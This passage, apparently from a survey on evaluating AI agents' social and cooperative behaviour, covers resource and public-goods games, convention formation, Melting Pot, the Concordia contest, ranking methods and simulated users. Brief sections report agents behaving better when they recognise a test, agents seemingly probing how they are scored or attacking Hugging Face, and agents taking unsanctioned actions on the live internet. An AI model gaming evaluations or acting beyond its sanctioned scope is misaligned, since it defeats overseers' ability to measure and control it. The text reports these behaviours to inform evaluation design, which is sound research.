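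The same study compared written questions with live play. In one test of 150 problems, each model was shown a state of the resource and chose how much to take, without talking to anyone. Scores on this test accounted for 92 percent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived in live play. This link is stronger than most links between social questions and live behaviour, probably because the test involved the same decision that the agent would later make. But many of the models' groups survived for about one month, so the result depends heavily on a few stronger models.

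The written test also poorly predicted how often a model would show restraint. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount in isolation at most 30 percent of the time, while in live play only 10.8 percent of GPT-4o's choices exceeded the sustainable limit. Discussion probably explains part of the difference, since groups that couldn't talk overused the resource by about 22 percent more. An evaluator could have used the test to choose the best model, but not to estimate how its group would behave.

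### Paying to enforce a norm

A group's norm may not last unless someone is willing to enforce it, and enforcement has a price. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public-goods game. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so an agent that contributes c_i tokens gets

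payoff = 20 − c_i + 1.6 · Σ_j c_j / N

where N is the number of agents sharing the pot. If all seven contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. But each token an agent contributes returns only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to that agent, so it would earn more by contributing nothing and living off the others.

Before contributing, agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Those who choose sanctions can spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 token to another agent's earnings, and each token spent on punishment removes 3. The agents can't exchange messages or recognise each other from one round to the next. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment.

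| Player | Average contribution | Choices to contribute 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

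Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished anyone. People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the reverse. A record of contributions alone would make Llama look like a human cooperator, but it maintained cooperation differently, in a way that might fail against a determined free rider. The experiment did not test this because Llama played only with copies of itself.

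Earnings are no better as a measure of norm-following. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned nearly 7 tokens less per round. From its contributions alone, it should have earned about 48.9 tokens, including the 20 set aside for sanctions. Punishment accounts for the missing 7.5 tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment costs the two agents 4 tokens in total. A group avoids this loss if nobody deserves punishment, but also if it lets free riders go unpunished.

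Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that reasoning models cooperated less than the others, but the pattern varied. o1-mini stopped contributing, while o3-mini at medium effort kept giving about half its tokens and always chose the group with sanctions. The researchers ran these experiments in early 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced, and tested two of the five reasoning setups only once. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes more cautiously from this and later research that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation.

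In both games, the agents knew how their choices affected their earnings, and their training data may have included similar games. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by not telling agents how the resource worked, so they had to learn from their own results and from what they saw of others'. The agents could pay to punish one another, and each round they proposed a group norm in plain language and voted on it.

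The researchers then removed parts of this arrangement. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor see how others were doing survived an average of 16.2 rounds, out of a possible 50. Groups that could only see others' results lasted 17.6 rounds, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. Copying successful neighbours may be a poor strategy when their success comes from overfishing. But voting didn't help every model, as GPT-4o groups that could only vote lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

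We can't tell from survival time alone whether GPT-4o's groups broke good norms or followed bad ones. An agent in this simulation starves if it catches too little, and a group's run ends when its first member dies. Some groups that started with generous norms ended this way even though they could have fished more. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator would have to compare each agent's catch with the norm its group had just adopted.

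### Learning a convention from scratch

Conventions such as which side to pass on have no correct answer until a group settles on one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) observed language models settle on conventions in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Each interaction paired two random agents from a population of 24 copies of the same model, and each agent picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a group.

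All four models reached a shared convention, three of them by about the fifteenth round. Populations often favoured particular letters, even when agents tested alone did not. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction, agents picked M 56.3 percent of the time, and whole populations then tended to settle on it.

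The cause was how agents responded to failure. Suppose an agent plays M and then Q, and fails both times because its partners play Q and then M. It picks M next with 84.8 percent probability. If the letters are swapped throughout, it picks Q with only 45.1 percent probability. The two probabilities would be equal if the agent had no preference between the letters.

Flint Ashery and colleagues found this bias by giving single agents made-up histories, so it could be detected without a live population. But a test with an empty history did not detect it, and the researchers knew which histories to try because they had seen what happened in groups. Evaluators can therefore use a live experiment to decide which written tests to build.

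In a further experiment, the researchers started with a population that already shared a convention and added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 70B to 67 percent with Llama 2. An earlier experiment with people found that about 25 percent was enough. The Llama 3 test used a larger population and a shorter memory than the others, so differences between the models may explain only part of this range.

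Neither result clearly shows more social competence. An agent that abandons its office's custom because of one stubborn visitor is easy to manipulate, but one that resists until two thirds of its colleagues have changed will fail to coordinate with most of them. These populations also consisted of copies of one model, which respond to failure in the same way. The Concordia contest was a harder test because visitors had to learn the habits of strangers.

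### Whose norms count as correct?

Groups disagree about what is appropriate, so a single answer key can mark an agent wrong for following the customs of the people it is with. Averaging ratings can make this worse. If half the raters give 2 out of 9 to calling a senior manager by her first name and the other half give 8, a model that answers 5 matches the average exactly but no individual rater's score. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting results for each group separately and telling the agent which group it is dealing with. Flint Ashery and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI agents still struggled to represent more than one culture.

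The live experiments avoid an answer key in different ways. Piatti and colleagues judge a group by whether its resource lasts, whatever rule it adopts. Gupta and colleagues let agents write their own rules. In the letter game, any convention is as good as any other, so the evaluator only has to check whether agents share one. An evaluator could test Ines's assistant similarly by placing it in two simulated offices, one where people give notice before changing the calendar and one where they don't, and checking whether it adapts to each. An assistant that always gives notice would pass in the first office by habit but fail to adapt in the second.

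Adapting to a group is sometimes wrong. Sellers who agree to keep prices high may follow their norm perfectly at their customers' expense, and a group can sustain a shared resource for years under a rule that gives one member nearly everything. If Ines's assistant joined an office that customarily hid mistakes from clients, most people would want it to refuse to take part. Evaluators therefore have to decide in advance which norms an agent should keep regardless of what the people around it do, and they can't determine this from records of how those people behave.

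## How should partners be chosen for a live test?

Live tests can include partners who break rules or follow unfamiliar customs, which recorded data tends to lack, but the evaluator has to choose the mix of partners. That choice can determine which agent ranks first, because a live score depends on the partners as well as the agent.

Suppose agent A averages 9 points out of 10 with cooperative partners and 1 point with exploiters, who take advantage of any concession. Agent B averages 6 and 5. If p is the share of partners who cooperate, the overall averages are

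A: 9p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 + 8p

B: 6p + 5 · (1 − p) = 5 + p

A ranks first only if 7p is greater than 4, so more than four sevenths of the partners (about 57 percent) must be cooperators.

| Share of cooperators | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 5.2 |

Every row is correct for its own mix of partners, so running more episodes wouldn't settle which agent is better. Ines might want A for arranging meetings with her colleagues and B for dealing with strangers' sales agents. If an evaluator reports a separate score for each kind of partner, Ines can weight the scores by her own mix. That mix can also change after release, since an agent known for giving in will attract exploiters.

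If nobody can estimate p, the evaluator can compare the agents' worst scores. This favours B by 5 to 1, but a very rare kind of partner can decide the result.

### Copies and strangers

Self-play, in which an agent interacts with copies of itself, is the easiest live test to set up because it needs only one agent. It tends to overstate the agent's social competence, since copies share habits that other agents don't. If Ines's assistant writes that Tuesday "might be tricky", a copy of it will probably understand this as a refusal, but an assistant from another developer might book Tuesday.

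Copies of a cooperative agent are also cooperative, so self-play doesn't show how the agent responds to a partner that defects. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, both with copies of themselves and with one another. When one of them played a small model that tended to defect, both ended up defecting. The larger model wasn't necessarily at fault, because defecting is a reasonable response to a defector.

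In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), GPT-4.1 played a trading game in which each player needed the other's help to finish. One partner, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept all its promises to pay for help, while another, Qwen-3-30B, kept only 6 percent. When GPT-4.1 moved first with Qwen without a binding contract, it scored 0. Contracts that automatically transferred the payment solved this problem. An evaluator who used only Haiku as the partner would not have discovered that GPT-4.1 could fail this way.

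Self-play can also make agents look worse than they are. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that playing with a copy helps when both players need to make the same choice but hurts when they need to make different ones. For example, two copies that meet in a doorway may both step aside, then both step forward. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of different models did better than pairs of copies when the negotiators' interests conflicted most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8 percent of the possible joint gain, while two copies of Claude achieved 63.7 percent and two copies of GPT-5 Mini achieved 68.2 percent. The advantage shrank as the negotiators' goals became more compatible.

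In Hanabi, agents trained by reinforcement learning usually score much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) has preliminary evidence, from only one pair of models, that language models behave differently. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 in self-play and o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Language models learn from similar text, which may give them more conventions in common.

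Self-play is the right test for the narrower question of what would happen if everyone used the same agent. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, point out that agents can each serve their own users competently and still produce a poor result for the group. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) put ten copies of a model in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. Groups of o3 achieved 17 percent of what perfect play would have, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent. These figures suggest that assistants in an office could cooperate poorly if they all ran on o3, but they don't show how a single o3 assistant would do among helpful colleagues.

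*PieArena* (2026) uses different partners to test different claims about negotiation. Pairing a model with a copy of itself shows how much value the two can create together, games between different models produce the competitive ranking, and games with trained human negotiators allow a comparison with people. When the models had extra supporting code, no model and its copy created significantly less value together than pairs of people did. That result doesn't show how much value a model and a person would create together, so the games with people are also necessary.

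### Melting Pot and its background populations

An evaluator who wants to know how an agent treats strangers needs held-out partners, which neither the agent nor its developer has met. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a large test around this idea in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Each test scenario combines a setting, which includes the map and the rules, with a background population, which is the other agents in that setting. Developers can train their agents in the setting as much as they like, but never with the background population.

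Leibo and colleagues explain the design with a maker of self-driving cars, who can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore tests agents both as residents, who outnumber the background agents, and as visitors, who are outnumbered. The score is the average return of the m focal agents alone:

score = (1/m) Σ_i R_i

where R_i is the total reward that focal agent i collects. A third kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved like that. Some groups failed this test because their members had specialised. Each did its own job well and relied on others to do the rest.

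Melting Pot trained its partners by rewarding each one for a particular behaviour, because creating hundreds of them by hand would have taken too long. For example, in a game where players must sometimes stop picking berries to clean a river, one partner cleans only when others are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios in 21 settings.

Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise their own reward and others to maximise the group's. In two coordination games, some of the group-minded agents did about as well in training as the selfish ones, but much worse with strangers, scoring closer to random play. They had met only cooperators in training and learned no defence against defectors. But in the river game, only group-minded agents learned to do significantly better than random play.

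Holding out partners doesn't stop agents from overfitting to the settings. In a later Melting Pot contest, 23 teams entered agents, which the organisers tested in 51 held-out scenarios. Contestants knew the settings in advance, and Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, note that the winner reportedly used hard-coded behaviour tailored to particular ones. They also found that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation, while some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities. An evaluator can reduce this problem by holding out settings as well as partners, and by separately reporting scores for scenarios that require cooperation.

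### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same design to language-model agents. Twenty-five teams submitted final entries, all of which ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Smith and colleagues chose a single model so that teams with more money couldn't buy an advantage.

The contest had five settings: reality-show contestants talked and then chose whether to cooperate, friends tried to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. The background agents included naive altruists, stubborn characters, and conditional cooperators, who cooperate if others do.

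The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score possible in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Expected scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, convention-following, coordination, or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

However, the contest can't fully separate these abilities. Smith and colleagues tagged four of the five settings, all but haggling, as requiring persuasion. Convention-following appeared only in the reality show. The lower scores for these two abilities could therefore come from anything else that made haggling easier or the reality show harder.

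Several contestants said their agents had done markedly better during development than on the held-out scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios. But the held-out scenarios included some uncooperative populations, so they may have been harder. Running the baseline on both sets could distinguish the two explanations. The held-out scenarios are probably harder if the baseline's score falls as much as the entrants' scores do, and overfitting is more likely if only the entrants' scores fall.

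Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the contest with stronger models, so its scores are a poor guide to current agents. Later tests with stronger models cover narrower skills. PieArena includes GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but tests only negotiation. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models as of February 2026 at chess, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to find the two who are secretly eliminating the others, so the game tests persuasion and lie detection, but not whether a newcomer can learn a group's customs.

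### Turning results into a ranking

Most contests summarise their results with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess. If agents i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64 percent. In a social test, winning can mean scoring higher in the same scenario, so the two agents don't have to interact with each other.

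Elo assumes that skill lies on a single scale, so the odds of winning multiply from one pairing to the next. If A beats B 60 percent of the time, A's odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60 percent of the time, A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a win rate of about 69 percent. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proves that ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the odds multiply in this way.

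They don't fit if the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) shows how a cycle can arise even when each ranking is consistent. Suppose three agents rank as follows in three scenarios.

| Scenario | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling | A | B | C |
| Strike | B | C | A |
| Choosing a pub | C | A | B |

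A does better than B in two of the three scenarios, B does better than C in two, and C does better than A in two. Elo gives all three agents the same rating, as it would if they were identical, so the ratings don't show that each is best in a different scenario.

Near-copies also distort Elo ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats agent B 55 percent of the time, B beats agent C 52 percent of the time, and A beats C 90 percent of the time. If the tournament includes ten copies of B, the results against B dominate the ratings, and Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 percent of the time.

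Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents. An agent that beats every other agent in a majority of scenarios is a Condorcet winner. Voting methods differ in what they do when no such winner exists. Copeland's method counts how many rivals each agent beats. Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that would complete a cycle. Maximal lotteries, which Lanctot and colleagues favour, gives each agent a probability of being chosen. In the example above, A, B and C would each get one third, showing that no majority ranking separates them.

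Voting avoids comparing points from different scenarios, but it ignores how much better one agent did than another. An agent that is slightly better than its rival in two scenarios and far worse in a third wins the vote two to one. If the third scenario involves a fraudster, Ines might prefer the agent that lost. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) adds that nobody knows how well voting methods work when some results are missing or some agents have played much more than others.

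Some cycles also arise by chance. If three agents are equally good and chance decides which one comes out ahead in each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so an evaluator would see a false cycle a quarter of the time.

Smith and colleagues ranked the Concordia entries with Elo and with voting methods. The first four columns of ranks come from the first stage, when the entries played with background agents that the organisers designed. The last column gives the Elo ranking from the final, in which the five leading entries and the baseline played one another.

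| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked pairs | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 |
| Fluffy Agent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 |
| CGCal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 |
| Loss Aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 |

Megamind came first or tied for first under all four methods, then finished last in the final, just behind the baseline. No aggregation method could have predicted this from the first stage, because the partners had changed. Chance may also have contributed, since Megamind led CGCal by only 24 Elo points in the first stage, equivalent to a win rate of about 53 percent. In the final, CGCal finished 128 points ahead of Megamind, equivalent to a win rate of about 68 percent.

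### How many episodes, and with how many partners?

The same agent can score differently each time it meets the same partner. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d between two agents, at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator needs roughly

n = 16 · s² / d²

independent episodes per agent, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. If s is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 144 episodes per agent, and detecting half that difference takes four times as many. The study of groups of o3 ran each model five times.

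Models need to play many more times when a game involves a lot of luck. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 40 chess games per pair of models but 20,000 poker hands. They also dealt each sequence of poker hands twice, with the players' seats and cards swapped, which reduces the effect of lucky cards. In Werewolf, where a model's result also depends on its role and teammates, they estimated a separate skill for each role from about 31,000 games.

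More episodes with the same few partners can't make up for having too few partners. If an evaluator draws m partners at random from those the agent might meet, and runs k episodes with each, the standard error of the average score is

√(s_p² / m + s_e² / (m · k))

where s_p is the standard deviation of the agent's true average from one partner to another, and s_e is the standard deviation between episodes with the same partner. The table assumes that s_p is 0.2 and s_e is 0.3.

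| Partners | Episodes with each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.141 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.036 |

If a test has only two partners, running ten thousand episodes is hardly better than running a hundred. Twenty characters played by one language model also count as fewer than twenty partners, because they share that model's weaknesses. Having few scenarios limits a test in the same way. Smith and colleagues give a standard error of 0.005 for the average score of 0.426, but the contest had only 14 held-out scenarios. If average scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, the choice of scenarios alone adds a standard error of about 0.05 to any claim about cooperation in general.

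Some abilities show up only when a partner stays for a long time. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) had pairs of characters meet for 40 episodes with a memory of their earlier meetings. All the language models they tested, since replaced by newer ones, got worse at reaching their goals as the episodes went on, a decline that a test with a new partner every time would miss. Short summaries of past meetings helped, but even the best models did much worse than people in scenarios that required using what had happened earlier.

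### When the partners change

Developers often update or withdraw the models that evaluators use as partners. If Ines's assistant scores 0.6 in March and 0.7 in September, it may have improved, or its partners may have become easier to deal with. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues accessed all their models through the providers' public services, so a later evaluator may not be able to recreate the same games.

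An evaluator can save a fixed copy of a partner if its developer has released the model for others to run. If not, the evaluator can keep an old version of the assistant and run it again alongside the new one. If the old version's score also rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the change in partners probably explains the increase. This assumes the new partners affect both versions equally.

Elo ratings have the same problem because they only measure agents relative to one another. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest chess model's rating to 0, so removing that model would shift every rating. They also matched the models against a chess program at several fixed skill levels to provide an outside reference. Negotiation has no standard opponent that is as well established, although evaluators could agree on a few fixed ones.

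Fixed partners make scores comparable over time, but developers can learn to exploit them. An evaluator can keep one set of partners for comparison and replace another set before every test. If an agent's score rises with the fixed partners but not with the new ones, its developer has probably adapted it to the test.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, or may try to find out how it is scored, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done. It may recognise a social test because the calendars are too tidy, or because a colleague breaks an office rule within minutes of the agent's arrival.

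Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic by basing them on real work, with private details removed. They can also change one clue that the scenario is a test at a time. Suppose the assistant gives notice before 98 percent of its changes when the calendars are obviously invented, but before only 80 percent when they look real. The difference suggests that it behaves better when it suspects a test. Evaluators can also compare its conduct in tests with how its work logs show it behaving in similar situations.

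If the evaluator can read the agent's private reasoning, mentions of a test are useful evidence that the agent suspects one. Their absence proves little, because an agent can respond to a clue without mentioning it. Changing the clues can also miss this sensitivity, because the evaluator can only change the ones they thought of.

### Protecting people outside the test

An agent that can send messages or use the internet can affect people who never agreed to take part. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

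The safest approach is to cut the agent off from the internet and give it copies of the services it needs and simulated people to interact with. The evaluator should check that the isolation works before starting, monitor the agent, and be able to stop it immediately. If the test needs real people, they should know about it and agree to take part.

A closed test can also measure harm to bystanders. Leibo and colleagues calculated how much the background agents earned in Melting Pot and how equally they shared it. On average, background agents earned more with group-minded focal agents than with selfish ones, a difference that the focal agents' own score would not have shown.

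Isolation can make a test easier for the agent to recognise, because a world without real websites or strangers looks artificial. Loosening the isolation adds realism but puts outsiders at more risk, so it makes sense to start in a closed simulation and add real contacts only after the agent has behaved well there. The agent may still behave worse outside the simulation, so the first real contacts should be few, willing, and closely supervised.

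## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Tests with real people are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use simulated users instead. The human proxies in Hanabi learned from records of human play, but most simulated users are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions.

Most of the evidence on how well simulated people replace real ones comes from customer service, where a customer wants a refund or a different flight and the agent's job is to help. Negotiators and colleagues more often have reasons to refuse or withhold information. The customer-service results therefore suggest which errors to look for in tests of bargaining and cooperation, but not how large those errors will be.

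### How evaluators build a simulated user

Suppose an evaluator wants a simulated Ruth for testing Ines's scheduling assistant. The model's instructions might contain the following.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Meet for an hour this week, but never before 10 |
| Persona | Busy, brief, and irritated by repeated questions |
| Hidden information | She could move her Thursday appointment, but says so only if asked |
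| What she doesn't know | When Jonas is free |
| Stopping rule | Leave once a slot is confirmed, or after three unsuitable proposals |

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, write the process as

y_t ~ π_u( · | I, S, H_(t−1) )

where y_t is the simulated user's next message, π_u is the model playing the user, I is what the user knows and wants, S is their style of writing, and H_(t−1) is the conversation so far. The assistant sees the conversation but not I. If it could see I, it could often finish the task without asking Ruth anything.

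A simulated user can act as a partner, writing Ruth's messages, and as a rater, estimating how satisfied she would be afterwards. Some evaluators give the rating to a separate model judge. A model might write convincing messages and still rate the assistant too generously, so evaluators need to check each role separately.

### How 451 people compared with 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests by looking up and changing database records. In the study, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, then 31 simulators played them in the same tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The table shows some of the largest differences between the people and the simulators.

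| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
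| Tasks in which the agent succeeded | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

In one task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o replied in polite, complete sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add bags to a booking instead.

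The agent did better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, probably because the simulators gave it more information and resisted less. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

The success rates measure how often the database ended up in the expected state, which isn't the same as satisfying the customer. People considered the task a success in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 percent of those it passed. Either judgment can be wrong, since the check can reject a valid alternative solution and a customer can't see whether the agent has changed the wrong order.

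GPT-5.1 rated the experience of using an agent more highly than people did. Its scores were 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Training may improve simulators' ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that ratings from its trained simulators correlated better with people's than ratings from models that had only received instructions.

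Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated partner more like a person by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show frustration after errors. The instructions made it less like a person overall. In 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the share showing emotion fell.

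The people in this study were also playing a part, since none of them needed the refund or the flight. Nearly all lived in the United States and spoke English as their main language. The researchers kept only the conversations that passed a model's quality screening. This may have removed some of the careless or confused behaviour that simulators lack, in which case the real gap is larger than the one measured.

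### Errors that depend on the user

A simulator may represent some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four simulators as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators could mistake this gap of nearly 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

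For the comparison with people, they chose 18 tasks of varying difficulty. Three were tasks in which the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated user, three were tasks in which it had succeeded once, and so on up to five successes. They then calculated

calibration error = Σ_i w_i · | s_people(i) − s_simulated(i) |

where s is the agent's success rate at difficulty level i, in percent, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

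| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. The difference between the two American dialects was clearer, and it remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3, respectively.

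An average can hide such errors. The researchers' choice of tasks made the success rate with simulated users exactly 50 percent, almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English. But the simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8 percent of conversations about tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39.0 percent of conversations about tasks it had completed 60 percent of the time in simulation.

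Part of the error on the hardest tasks comes from simulating each task only five times. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 percent of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Some tasks that looked impossible in simulation were therefore probably just hard, and the agent would have succeeded at some of them with more simulated runs.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar measure and found that an unrealistic simulator can still give fairly accurate success rates. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. But its communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 87.4 between different groups of people. An evaluator can't tell from the style alone whether the success rates are accurate.

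Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched by difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated users, but only 24.5 percent of those with people. In 62.2 percent of the failures with people, the main cause was the user, who might, for example, have misunderstood something or done only part of what the task required. A socially competent agent might notice and repair such misunderstandings, but a developer who tested only with simulated users would see fewer of them.

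### Simulators that break their own rules

A simulator has to follow its instructions even if it isn't meant to be realistic. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether seven simulators did this in 375 customer-service tasks. Another model wrote several criteria for each task, such as not giving an account number until the agent asked for it. A simulator passed only if it met every criterion.

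Changing the simulator raised GPT-5.5's average success rate from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. In 24.4 percent of the agent's successful runs, the simulated user broke at least one rule. In one telecoms task, the customer gave a name and phone number before the agent asked for either. In another, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never did.

Telling the agent too much was the most common failure, but it lowered the success rate by only 4.3 points on average, so an evaluator who looked only at success rates would probably miss it. In successful runs where it happened, the agent asked fewer questions and made about one fewer tool call. These runs are therefore weaker evidence that the agent can find out what a customer needs.

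These scores measure whether simulated users follow instructions, not whether they behave realistically, since real customers also volunteer their names. The judging also missed some failures. The simulated user failed to take a required action in 54 telecoms runs, but 23 of those runs still passed every criterion.

*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how human six simulators sounded, using 795 real conversations as the standard. Model judges rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as the most human, but a simulator could score well and still use a wider or narrower vocabulary than people did. The scores also depended heavily on which model was judging. When GPT-4o played the user, its rated similarity to the real person ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 out of 1.

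The study also tested how much the simulators depended on having a goal. With no stated goal, they sounded so unnatural that judges nearly always identified them in one set of conversations. When Claude was given only a short topic instead of a full description of the user's aims, it sounded more human but behaved less like the real user. The judge preferred it to the real person 84 percent of the time, up from 62 percent. A simulated Ruth could sound convincing while pursuing a goal that the real Ruth doesn't have.

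### When one model writes both sides

Some researchers have a single model write both characters' lines in a conversation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this with conversations between separate agents that each knew only their own character's goals and secrets. They used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which newer models have long since replaced, in scenarios from SOTOPIA.

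In one scenario, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. A model that writes both parts can see both lists of friends, so it can have one character ask about the right person almost immediately. On average, the shared friend's name first appeared 13 percent of the way through these conversations, compared with 39 percent when separate agents had to search for it. The characters written by one model seemed better at finding common ground because the model didn't have to search.

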